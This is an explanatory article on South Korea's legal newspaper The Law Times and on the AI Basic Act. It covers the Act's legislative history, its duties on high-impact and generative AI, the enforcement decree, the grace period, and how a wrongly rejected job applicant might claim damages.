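# The Law Times of Korea (Beopryul Sinmun) and its coverage of the AI Basic Act

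## The newspaper, its readers and its interest in AI

The Law Times (법률신문, Beopryul Sinmun) is South Korea's main legal newspaper. It was founded on 1 December 1950 and writes chiefly for legal professionals. In an interview published in December 2025 by The Asia Business Daily, a Seoul business newspaper, chief executive Lee Soo-hyung called it a public institution for the legal community. Lee said the paper also aims to make the general public more comfortable with the law. Machine translations often print its name as "Legal Times", but it is separate from Korea's own Legal Times and from Canada's Law Times.

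The Asia Business Daily carries Law Times articles in English under a partnership, and ten of them from spring 2026 suggest what the paper covers. Some report news of the legal profession and related institutions, such as a planned merger of two law firms or a dispute between police and prosecutors over an arrest warrant. Others report a single judgment, with the judge, docket number and sum awarded, as in the case of a woman in her seventies whom a marathon runner struck on a crossing. Reporters often print a lawyer's bar exam or training institute class, a detail that means little outside the profession. Judges, lawyers and professors also contribute signed pieces giving their own opinions. None of the paper's articles on the AI Basic Act was available, so its reporting on courts, lawyers and legal technology is the best available evidence of how it approaches AI.

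The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. A basic act (기본법) sets out, mostly in outline, the state's aims and policies for a whole field. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. It follows official Korean guidelines in using "framework act", though "basic act" is more literal. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, placed the law between a European model built on basic rights and an American one built on industrial growth, somewhat nearer the American. The Act still binds companies directly. Articles 31 to 36, of the 43 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official listing (2025), contain the main duties, such as telling people that a service runs on AI. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed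 it on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. An enforcement decree, which is a government regulation, fills in details the Act leaves open. Notices and guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) rank below the decree. Four days after the vote, the law firm Shin & Kim explained in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) that the decree would settle the scope of "high-impact AI", meaning AI in listed fields such as hiring or medical care that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Notices and guidelines would spell out matters such as risk management and human oversight. The decree took effect on the same day as the Act, and the ministry followed it with five guidelines, which Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) lists.

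### The "Rule of Code" and Law Expo Seoul 2025

The Law Times has a business interest in AI as well as reporting on it. Lee Soo-hyung, who had run the paper for three years by then, began the December 2025 interview with The Asia Business Daily by describing the economics of the legal profession. More than 40,000 lawyers had registered with the Korean Bar Association, and about 1,700 people were joining the profession each year. The legal market had stayed between 7 and 10 trillion won for more than a decade, and the average lawyer brought in about 250 million won a year. Lee expected a falling population to shrink the market further.

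Lee's solution was to sell abroad and ally with technology companies. In Lee's account of history, the rule of God gave way to the rule of kings and then to the rule of law, which is now giving way to a "Rule of Code" dominated by technology. Lee argued that law firms could turn a 7 trillion won market into a 70 trillion won industry by allying with companies built on engineering and mathematics. Lee granted that a country of 50 million people could never support such a figure, but pointed instead to a world population of 5 billion, a hundred times larger, and to K-pop, whose market had already passed 10 trillion won.

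Lee's account of the problem is better supported than the proposed solution. Songs can cross borders without a licence, but most Korean lawyers have trained in Korean law and are licensed to practise it in Korea. Lee did not estimate what foreign clients would buy from them or explain what a Rule of Code would mean for legislation. The interview does not mention the AI Basic Act, which was then six weeks from taking effect. The forecast of 70 trillion won has little support, but it does show what direction the head of the newspaper wants the profession to take and which companies Lee wants it to work with.

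Many of those companies took part in Law Expo Seoul 2025, which The Law Times organised and which ran from 3 to 5 December at the aT Center in the south of the city. The co-hosts were the In-House Counsel Forum, an association of company lawyers, and Messe Esang. According to The Asia Business Daily, ten of the largest law firms had stands, among them Kim & Chang, Bae, Kim & Lee, Yulchon, Shin & Kim and Hwawoo, and each sent three to five people to explain its specialist teams. Twenty-one legal technology companies also exhibited, and visitors could try SuperLawyer, an AI service from the Korean company Law&Company, as well as Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and the legal research service LBox AI. Other exhibitors included recruiters, a bank, a furniture brand and a wellness club. Lee said that the event would become annual and that the newspaper's business department, with about four employees,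 had run it.

AI was the main topic of the lectures. Jung Jae-heon, the first lawyer to lead the telecoms company SK Telecom, predicted that AI would widen lawyers' work by increasing the supply of legal services and bringing in clients who had previously gone without. Jeong Jae-sung, a vice president of Law&Company, compared AI to a horse that people should ride rather than race against. Park Young-sun, a former minister for small businesses and startups, said Britain passed its "Red Flag Act" to protect the horse-drawn carriage trade and lost its lead in cars to the United States.

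Park's story is an argument against regulating a technology early, and she told it seven weeks before Korea's AI law took effect. The Asia Business Daily's account of the expo doesn't mention that law. The only speaker it reports as addressing AI's mistakes is Cho In-seon of the law firm YK, who described the checks YK applies when its lawyers use the firm's in-house AI system. Jung's prediction is plausible, but it depends on whether people who cannot afford a lawyer today will hire one after consulting AI, and the account gives no evidence of that.

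### AI in law offices and courtrooms

The paper's reporters have written about AI less enthusiastically. In August 2026 Baek Jin-woo described four criminal cases in which defendants had blamed AI and the courts had rejected their claims. The article appeared in English as The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Did It"... But It Was a Lie After All*. One man had sent a victim 103 emails, some with screenshots of sexual videos, and his lawyer blamed a malfunctioning AI program on his phone. Neither of them could show what the program had done, and a court in Busan fined the man 5 million won. Another defendant, accused of threatening murder in response to a comment, suggested that the indictment identified no victim because AI might have written the comment. The other two claimed that AI had doctored videos of assaults.

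Baek's cases concern proof more than liability. No judge had to decide who is liable for damage caused by an AI system, because no defendant showed that AI had been involved. Kwak Jun-ho, one of the lawyers Baek quoted, said that a defendant needs objective, scientific evidence for such a claim to succeed. Cho Yong-woo, another of the lawyers, said that when a defendant disputes a video, investigators should gather further proof that the defendant was there, such as public transport card records.

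The spring 2026 selection includes an American judgment against the Korean game company Krafton, in which the court admitted the chief executive's conversation with a generative AI tool as evidence. Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, with up to $250 million more to follow if the studio performed well. The chief executive later asked the tool how to handle a dispute with the studio's leaders, and dismissed them despite internal warnings. The point for the paper's readers, given in the headline, was that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with a lawyer confidential, had not covered the conversation.

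The newspaper also covers deception of the courts. In February 2026 Park Seong-dong reported on a defendant whom prosecutors had charged with forging private documents and obstructing officials by deceiving a judge, prosecutors and police. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Documents Used in Fraud and Court Deception* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, appears to concern the same person. It describes a 27-year-old who used AI to forge bank balance certificates, avoided detention for a time and committed fraud worth about 320 million won. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so some details may be wrong.

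Courts are learning to use AI. Park Su-yeon's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released* sets out sample instructions that a judge might give a model. One tells the model to argue a case as counsel for each side in turn, rebutting the previous argument each time. Another tells it to search a particular database of precedents and base its answer on current statutes and case law. The second instruction is meant to reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, though it can only work if the model has access to the database.

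Korean lawyers have already cited AI-fabricated precedents in court. The law firm Daeryun's December 2025 newsletter, *시행 약 50일 앞둔 AI기본법, 기업 준비사항 최종 정리*, carried an item on the first discovery of such precedents in a Korean court filing. General newspapers covered the judiciary's response. The judiciary set up a task force in November 2025. By the end of March 2026, according to Financial News' *Fake precedents generated by AI could lead to full litigation costs* (2026), it had proposed letting courts order a party to pay all the costs of a case if the party caused delay or needless expense by submitting unchecked, false AI-generated material. In June, Lee Seung-ku's *AI 'ghost cases' haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026) reported that the court administration was considering changes to legislation and procedure, including fines.

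The time AI saves helps explain why lawyers take the risk. According to the headline of Baek Seung-eun (2026), *하루종일 걸리던 서면, 2시간이면 '뚝딱'*, a service at the level of a newly qualified lawyer can finish a brief in two hours that once took all day. Prosecutors also use such tools. They signed a contract for LBox AI after a trial run in the first half of 2025, and an official told The Asia Business Daily that use had risen steadily since. LBox said that LBox AI keeps hallucinations to a minimum.

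The organised bar has been less welcoming to legal technology companies, but The Law Times has published their views. In March 2024 its reporter Lee Soon-gyu, in *Developing 'Legal AI' to Enhance Brand Value*, interviewed an advocate of legal AI who argued that it would create work for lawyers, because people representing themselves could use it to find out whether they needed one. The interviewee also said that the law must change if it stands in the way. In a February 2025 column, *글로벌 리걸테크 시장 뛰는데…한국은 '제자리 걸음'*, Daeryun complained that the bar association's rules were holding the industry back. The Asia Business Daily's *Bipartisan Forum on AI Regulation Supplementation* covers a December 2025 event where speakers raised the matter with politicians, and where one demand was for a legal basis for legal technology.

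The Law Times has also reported the case for regulating lawyer-search services. The Ministry of Justice issued guidelines for these services in May 2025 to curb unfair advertising, but critics said that services were not following them. One complaint was that the lawyers who spent most on advertising appeared first on the big web portals. In April 2026 the lawmaker Park Ji-won proposed writing the core of the guidelines into the Attorney-at-Law Act. The bill would recognise online legal platforms as a lawful place for lawyers to advertise and make the limits on them enforceable, which would give the companies part of what they had asked for.

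### The interests of the commentators

Much of what newspapers publish to explain the AI Basic Act comes from law firms that sell advice on it. Jang (2026), in *"AI 규제 시장 열린다"…새 먹거리 찾는 로펌, TMT 조직 확대 속도전*, described firms hurrying to enlarge their technology teams as a market for advice on AI regulation opened. Several of the firms with stands at Law Expo Seoul sold such advice. Kim & Chang held a seminar on the Act's subordinate rules in September 2025 and advertised it through The Asia Business Daily's *Kim & Chang to Host Seminar on Subordinate Legislation*. Bae, Kim & Lee offered companies a free seminar on 2 February 2026, eleven days after the Act took effect. The Asia Business Daily put that firm's revenue for the previous year at 440.2 billion won, second only to Kim & Chang's. Hwawoo's lawyers began a weekly column on AI law in the online newspaper iNews24 in August 2026, announced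 in Jeong (2026), *AI시대, 실제 현장에서 마주하는 법적 쟁점은?*.

A firm looking for clients has reason to make a new law sound urgent and difficult, but once it has them, it has reason to read their duties narrowly. The same lawyer can face both pressures, so readers cannot tell from the commercial interest alone which way an article leans. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), for example, Hwawoo's Lee Kwang-wook told readers that a company does not fall under the Act's duties merely because its staff summarise internal documents with AI. That advice would save many companies legal fees. The same column urged every company to draw up an inventory of its AI systems, and some will hire a firm like Hwawoo to do it.

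The Law Times is even closer to those it covers, because exhibitors at its fair are its business partners as well as its subjects and potential contributors. Nothing in the articles described here shows that an exhibitor influenced their content. The two lawyers quoted on AI excuses came from firms that were not on the expo's list of the ten largest.

The same firms also have knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Shin & Kim says its technology group includes a former vice minister of the science ministry and a former chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The group also offers clients help with lobbying and legislation. Such people know how officials draft a decree and what companies ask about it. Anyone can check their statements about what the Act requires against its text, but there is often no second source for their reports of how officials apply it or how companies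 are preparing. A commentator's clients therefore matter more when judging those reports.

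## From the bill to entry into force, December 2024 to January 2026

Of the 19 bills behind the AI Basic Act, five were sponsored by members of the governing party, twelve by the opposition, and two by members of both camps, by Shin & Kim's count. In November 2024 a subcommittee reviewed the bills and merged them into one text, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the merged bill on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reported that companies welcomed it as an end to uncertainty.

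President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly impeached him on the 14th. The bill still passed on 26 December, with what Choi Kyung-jin called "overwhelming bipartisan support" in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, told The Asia Business Daily that the vote was "not the end but the beginning", because the ministry still had to write the subordinate rules.

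The ministry also had its own reasons to move fast. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argued that it put speed ahead of the quality of the rules and wanted to extend its authority to AI. It also had to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards, so it copied the European Union's AI Act in a milder form. The term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill, which lapsed on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean vote. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, notes that the ministry helped fund the paper.

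### The duties in the Act

The Act's duties fall on two kinds of AI business operators. A developer makes AI and provides it to others. Shin & Kim's examples are Naver with HyperCLOVA and OpenAI with ChatGPT. A deployer offers a product or service built on AI that a developer supplies. Examples are Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on developers' models, and an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer service chatbot. A business that only uses what the AI produces counts as a user, so someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is not an operator.

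The same company can be a user or a deployer, depending on how it uses AI. Moon Young-soo's *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"* (2026), an iNews24 report on a seminar for game companies, describes how Jung Ho-sun, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explained the difference. A studio that draws concept art or drafts quest text with a commercial AI tool is probably just a user. If it puts generative AI into the game itself, for instance to voice a character who answers players in real time, it becomes a deployer and must tell players that the game uses generative AI.

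Article 31 contains this duty of transparency. An operator must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. It must also label the output of generative AI, with a clearer notice for sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing. Lee Kwang-wook of Hwawoo explains that the advance notice can appear in the terms of service, in a manual or on screen, and that a label can be visible to people or readable only by machines. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is already obvious or where the operator uses it only for internal work.

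At the seminar, someone asked whether these rules require a game to label every screenshot a player takes if some of the scenery is AI-made. Jung thought that would be excessive and almost technically impossible. Jung said a studio would have enough legal protection if it put a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms and kept internal logs of its AI use. This was a lawyer's advice to game companies, and the ministry may take a stricter view.

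Article 32 concerns the largest models. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model. An operator whose model exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks and set up a system for managing them. It must then submit the results to the science minister, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

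For most companies the harder provisions are those on high-impact AI. CSET's translation of Article 2 lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that greatly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
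- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The government can add fields by decree. Under Article 33, an operator must check before launch whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the minister to confirm if it is unsure.

If the answer is yes, Article 34 applies. The operator must manage the system's risks and protect its users. It must also have a plan for explaining the main criteria behind the AI's results and giving an overview of the training data, and it must publish contact details for the people who supervise the system. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's draft notice on these responsibilities also called for written policies, named people accountable for them, and risk reviews by technical, legal and ethics staff from a system's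 design to its retirement.

Article 35 is weaker because it doesn't oblige operators of high-impact AI to complete an assessment of the AI's effect on people's basic rights. In the wording of *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they "should endeavour" to assess it.

The Act also applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. Under Article 36, a foreign company must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three tests, which Moon reports: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, 10 billion won from AI services in Korea, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative asks the ministry for confirmations under Article 33 and submits the results of safety measures under Article 32. Lee Seung-hoon, who chairs a body that rates games, told the seminar that a representative in name only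 could not do this work.

### The call for amendment, spring 2025

In March 2025, The Law Times published Ahn's *Silent on ChatGPT, but Why Not on Domestic Technology?*, a report on "reverse discrimination" against Korean legal technology companies, meaning rules that burden domestic firms more than foreign rivals. The article is about legal services, not the AI Basic Act, but the worry that Korean rules would hold back Korean companies was also central to the dispute over the Act.

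The Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Society had formed a committee of 65 experts on 25 February to study amendments, almost eleven months before the Act was due to take effect. The society's president, Choi Kyung-jin, chaired the committee's general subcommittee. The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reported that the committee would look at whom the Act covers, what it requires of them, and how the ministry investigates and punishes breaches. Critics in universities and industry said that lawmakers had rushed the Act and that it regulated AI more than it promoted it. They objected that "high-impact AI" and the requirement that AI be safe, reliable and accessible were vague, and feared that the Act could cover every company developing AI.

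Vague duties cost companies money even if nobody enforces them. A company that can't tell whether its product is high-impact has to pay for advice, prepare to meet the stricter rules or drop the product, and small companies can least afford to do any of these. The "de facto regulation" label is less fair to the Act as a whole. Articles 13 to 26 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's listing support the industry, with provisions for data centres, start-ups and specialist staff. But those articles mostly give tasks to the state, so a company looking in the Act for its own obligations will find mostly regulation.

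In reply, a senior ministry official told the paper that the ministry had decided to legislate first and supplement the Act later, through amendments or the decree, because AI was developing so quickly. The official added that the ministry would listen to industry and civic groups. There is a good argument for this approach. The Assembly would struggle to write a lasting definition of a serious risk from a technology that changes every few months, and officials can revise a decree or guideline without a new vote. But the approach also leaves the ministry to decide questions that the Assembly avoided, and companies had to plan for January 2026 without knowing the answers.

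ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) took the criticism further that September. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, praised the Act's support for industry but called some of its regulatory triggers blunt. It wanted the Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system to cover only systems that pose new governance problems. In the Korean edition, ITIF argued that the compute threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact designation would add administrative work without making companies more accountable.

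ITIF has a point about the threshold, because the computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a more efficient model may be just as capable but fall below the threshold. The complaint about paperwork is also fair when applied to the impact assessment, which an operator only has to try to carry out. It is weaker against Article 34, because a vendor that has to explain which factors its tool considers and who supervises it gives customers something they can check.

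### Drafting the decree

In September 2025 Park Seong-dong reported in the Law Times on British and American companies that wanted their law firms to use AI (*UK and US Companies Demand AI Use from Law Firms*). That month the science ministry presented its draft of the Act's subordinate rules. An official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had worked with a task force of more than 80 private experts and held 74 meetings. The official promised only "the minimum necessary regulations" (*AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*).

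The draft addressed some of the spring's complaints. It gave more detail on who had duties and how to recognise high-impact AI, and it set out the exceptions to the notice requirement. A company that had met a similar duty under another law would count as having met the one in the AI Basic Act. That should help companies that already answer to another regulator, such as makers of medical devices. The ministry also planned a period of guidance before imposing any administrative fines.

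American technology companies wanted more, and in October the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) told the ministry that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that the Act and draft used it inconsistently. CCIA asked for separate duties for developers, who build a system, and deployers, who put it into a service. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives the service, not a company that builds the AI into its own service. Separate duties would do more than lighten the rules, because a duty addressed to both may require each to provide information that only the other has. The developer knows how it trained a model, and the deployer knows what it is using the model for.

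On 12 November the ministry opened the draft decree to public comment for 40 days. Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), while industry said it would damage Korea's competitiveness. One of the groups' main objections was that too few systems would fall under the safety duties, whereas companies had complained since the spring that the Act might cover almost anything. They disagreed partly because the companies were reacting to the Act's open wording and the groups to the decree, which narrowed how the Act would apply.

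A week into the comment period, the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, so Korea was about to enforce its milder version of those rules before Europe enforced its own. On 22 December, the last day for comments, BSA (2025), an association of software companies, wrote that the concerns it had raised in October remained unresolved. It also addressed duties that the ministry had newly added. The ministry then had one month to finish its draft before the act took effect.

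### The two-step test

The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI, one of five it issued around the time the Act took effect, gives companies a two-step test. A system is high-impact only if someone uses it in a listed field and its effects there are serious enough. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, applied the test to hiring in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column for iNews24. The first step depends on what the AI is used for, not the company's industry, so a car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is using it in a listed field. Lee thinks the same field could extend to promotions and insurance underwriting, because the Act names hiring and loans only as examples.

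An employer might use two tools on job applications, one that corrects spelling and one that scores and ranks the applicants. Both pass the first step because they work on job applications. The second step is to weigh the scope, severity and frequency of the risk, what happens if the system fails, and how much people really take part in the decision. If the spelling tool fails, an application contains a mistake, but a recruiter still reads it and decides, so the tool is not high-impact. The ranking tool very probably is high-impact, because if it fails, good candidates end up at the bottom of the list and may never get an interview.

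The tool can in effect reject applicants even if, as the employer may reply, a person makes the final decision. Suppose that 500 people apply, and a recruiter reads only the 20 top-ranked files and signs 20 invitations. Nobody has looked at the other 480 applications. Lee Keun-woo argues that a name on the approval line will hardly make the tool's influence less serious if staff simply copy its ranking. A system that gives the recruiter only an approval button may even weaken the employer's case, because it leaves a record that the human review was a formality. The employer would have a better case if recruiters read the files before seeing the scores and often departed from the ranking.

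When the Act took effect, the ministry opened an online channel where companies can ask it to confirm whether their AI is high-impact, but it tells them to reach their own conclusion first and to ask only if they still need confirmation. A request must include a description of the product and an outline of its training data. An answer can take a long time, so Lee Keun-woo advises companies to allow for it in their launch schedules. Even a company that decides its AI is *not* high-impact should keep its reasons on file, since otherwise it can't prove that it checked. Companies that buy AI from others should secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and the documents behind it.

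### Whom the duties protect

The 480 rejected applicants are a problem for the Act as well as for the employer. The company that sells the ranking tool is an operator. If the employer uses the tool only for its own recruitment, it looks more like a user on the reading that Hwawoo's lawyers gave the game companies. The applicants are neither operators nor users, and belong to a separate group of people affected by AI.

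Sangchul Park considers this the main flaw in the ministry's rules. The original design was meant to protect affected people from developers and deployers. In Park's account, the ministry left the Act unchanged but used the subordinate rules to change whom it protects, so that operators now owe their duties to users, including companies further down the supply chain. A developer must then protect a business customer that often has more control over how the system works in practice. In the hiring example, the vendor must protect the employer, although the employer decides whether anyone reads the 480 files. Park, like CCIA, concludes that the law must distinguish between the actors in the supply chain, though CCIA was speaking for the companies that would bear the duties.

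In the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, Beham, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt, said that the Act was more concerned with attracting developers than the European law was. He argued that any AI regulation should offer some redress when AI violates a person's rights.

The applicants have some protection under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which, as Ko and colleagues point out, lets people object to certain automated decisions and ask for an explanation. Supporters of a light AI Basic Act can reasonably say that it didn't need to repeat those rights. But the rights apply to decisions that automated systems make, and an employer could argue that the recruiter's signature turned the ranking into a human decision. That argument might help the employer against the applicant, even though the signature does little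 for the employer under the ministry's test.

### The first day

The government set up a support desk for companies and allowed a grace period of at least a year, as Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* for the regulatory news service MLex. On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, Yoo criticised the ministry in a comment, *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, for not releasing key rules and guidelines in advance. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* says the guidelines came out that same day, while Shin & Kim says they came out after the Act took effect. On either account, companies had no time to redesign a product around the guidelines before the Act applied.

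The newspaper spoke to the only employee handling policy at an AI start-up, who had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read. The employee thought the company was better off than most because many others had nobody doing this work. In a December survey by Startup Alliance, a support organisation for new companies, only 2% of start-ups said they were preparing a plan for the Act. Another 48.5% did not know what was in it, and the same share knew about it but were not responding adequately. Some founders were reluctant to give the government internal documents and technical material, which made the support desk less useful.

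Jung Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance told the paper that start-ups were increasingly treating their technology as high-impact from the development stage, so that the Act would not put them out of business later. Critics had predicted this burden in the spring. Some companies were therefore taking precautions that the ministry's test might not have required.

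## Enforcement, liability and amendments since January 2026

Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand documents from an operator or send officials to investigate if it suspects a breach of the Act or receives a complaint. If it finds a breach, it can order the operator to stop or correct it. An operator that disobeys the order faces an administrative fine under Article 43 of up to 30 million won, regardless of the company's size.

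The ministry can impose a fine for two kinds of breach without first giving an order. The table follows the account Shin & Kim published in February 2026.

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
| Not appointing a domestic representative, for a foreign company that needs one | Fine |
| Not labelling the output of generative AI | Corrective order, then a fine if the operator disobeys |
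| Not meeting the safety duties for high-impact AI | Corrective order, then a fine if the operator disobeys |

The quicker penalty therefore applies to the simpler duty. A company that leaves a notice out of its terms of service risks an immediate fine, while one that sells a hiring tool without a risk management plan pays no fine if it obeys the order to write one. This is partly reasonable, because anyone can see whether a notice exists, but whether a risk plan is good enough is a matter of judgement, and it is fair to tell a company what is wrong before fining it. However, a vendor can save money by waiting for the order before writing a plan.

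A foreign company that has paid a fine for disobeying an order must also appoint a domestic representative, even if its revenue and user numbers are below the usual thresholds.

### The grace period

The ministry has said it will hold back investigations, corrective orders and fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. According to Shin & Kim, it will investigate before then only in extremely exceptional cases, such as a fatal accident or a serious violation of human rights. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, instead uses "grace period" for the year between the Act's promulgation and its entry into force, when companies had no duties under it yet.

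The vendor of a high-impact hiring tool must already meet its safety duties and keep records of its compliance for five years. Daeryun (2026) wrote a week after the Act took effect that AI safety had moved from self-regulation to responsibility under explicit rules. A company that is still in breach when the ministry's grace period ends can be fined then. The grace period also doesn't bind other authorities, such as the Personal Information Protection Commission, or a court hearing a claim for damages.

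The ministry is unlikely to treat an ordinary harm from AI, such as one unfair rejection by an employer, as a serious social problem. During the grace period, the rejected applicant therefore has little to gain from complaining to the ministry and may have to sue.

### Three routes to damages

The Act gives an injured person no claim for damages. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's listing of the amended text, the last articles cover investigations, penalties and fines, which go to the state, and none covers compensation. By contrast, Article 39 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets a person harmed by a breach of that law claim damages, and the organisation that handled the data must prove that it was not at fault. Lawmakers proposed a separate law on AI liability in February 2023 (translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability*, 2023),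 but it had not passed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

The most general route is Article 750 of the Civil Act, which makes anyone who unlawfully harms another person, intentionally or negligently, pay for the damage. The claimant must normally prove the negligence, the loss and the causal link between them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation*, legal scholars who met in Seoul in June 2025 agreed that proving negligence or causation is a major obstacle for people harmed by AI.

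The Law Times's 2026 articles are more useful on proof than on the Act's penalties. The defendants in Baek Jin-woo's four criminal cases failed because they could not show what AI had done. Someone who sues over an AI system's mistake has a similar problem, often a worse one, because the company being sued holds the logs. Korean courts can order a party to produce documents, but Korea has no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side can demand large amounts of material from the other before trial.

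The Product Liability Act makes proof easier because a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. A court can also presume the defect and the causal link if the claimant shows that the harm happened during normal use, that its cause was under the manufacturer's control, and that such harm doesn't usually happen without a defect.

Product liability law defines a product as a manufactured or processed *movable*, which under the Civil Act must be a physical thing or a manageable natural force such as electricity. A car that brakes too late because of faulty software is a defective product, but when software runs on a remote server and the customer uses it through a web browser, it is hard to identify a movable. The argument for including such software is that a victim's rights should not depend on how a company delivers the same program. That is a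 good reason to change the definition, but the current wording favours the companies.

Contract is the third route, and it mainly helps businesses. An employer that buys a hiring tool can sue the vendor if the tool doesn't meet the contract's terms, or insist on a clause that makes the vendor cover claims from applicants. The applicants have no contract with the vendor, and usually none with the employer.

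### A wrongly rejected applicant

In the earlier example, the recruiter read only the top 20 of the 500 files the tool ranked. If the tool had failed to process the second page of one applicant's CV, it could have ranked that applicant 300th instead of tenth.

The applicant first has to find out whether AI was used. Article 3 of the AI Basic Act includes the principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation of its results, but the Act sets no fine for violating it. Unless the recruiter's signature rules it out, the applicant's better option is Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Yang cites as the source of people's rights over the use of AI.

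Even apart from the dispute over software, the applicant could not rely on product liability, because it covers harm to life, body or property, and a lost interview is none of these. The loss is hard to value for a claim under Article 750, because tenth place would have secured an interview but perhaps not the job. A court might compensate the applicant for distress, but it would need much stronger evidence to award lost salary.

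**Is a breach of the Act evidence of negligence?** Suppose the vendor never tested the tool on CVs longer than a page and had no plan for managing such risks, although Article 34 requires one. In Germany the applicant might have a direct claim, because section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person who breaches a protective law liable to those it protects. Korea has no such provision, and Park Shin-uk (2025), in *최근 인공지능법제의 사법(私法)상 함의*, concluded that a claim for damages was very unlikely to arise.

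That is a reason to doubt that a breach is enough for a claim, but the applicant can still use the breach as evidence under Article 750. A judge has to decide how much care the vendor should have taken, and a legal duty to manage risks is a good starting point. The breach is stronger evidence if it is closely connected to the harm. The missing risk plan is, since testing might have revealed the problem with second pages. A missing notice that the tool runs on AI would help the applicant less, because they would have ranked 300th anyway.

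The vendor's best reply is that it owed its duties to the employer. Sangchul Park's reading of the ministry's rules supports this. The applicant can answer that the Act defines high-impact AI by its effect on people's safety and basic rights, and that a hiring tool has this effect on applicants, whoever pays for it. The applicant's reading fits the text of the Act better, though a court might also give weight to the ministry's rules.

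None of this helps the applicant much against the employer. If the employer counts as a user, the Act imposes none of these duties on it, even though it decided to leave 480 files unread. The applicant would have to show ordinary negligence, for instance that nobody ever compared the ranking with a sample of the files. If the tool marked women down, the applicant could also rely on the Equal Employment Opportunity Act's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment.

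**Is compliance a defence?** A vendor that has carried out all its duties has good evidence that it took care. But the duties are general, so a company can write a respectable risk plan that overlooks a fault such as missing second pages. If customers had complained about missing pages and the vendor did nothing for months, its compliance would help it little, and the records it has to keep might show when it learned of the fault. A confirmation from the ministry that a tool is *not* high-impact is also of limited use, because it settles how the tool is classified, not whether it works.

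The Product Liability Act contains a narrow compliance defence, which requires the manufacturer to show that following a standard set by law caused the defect. Article 34 requires a vendor to manage risks but does not prescribe how the software should read a CV, so following it could hardly have caused this defect.

Liability between the two companies depends on what each did. The vendor should bear most of the loss if it knew about the fault and kept quiet, but the employer should bear most of it if it ignored the vendor's warning to check low-ranked files. An employer that sets its own scoring rules, such as a penalty for career breaks, is responsible for them. If both companies were negligent, a court can treat them as joint wrongdoers under Article 760 of the Civil Act. The applicant could then claim the whole sum from either company, and the two would divide it between themselves, often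 under their contract.

In practice, the employer is easier to sue. The applicant dealt with the employer, and Park Shin-uk notes that an AI system's results usually reach the outside world through whoever uses it, which makes a claim against the distributor difficult. But the Act puts the duties on the vendor and none on the employer, which the applicant is more likely to sue.

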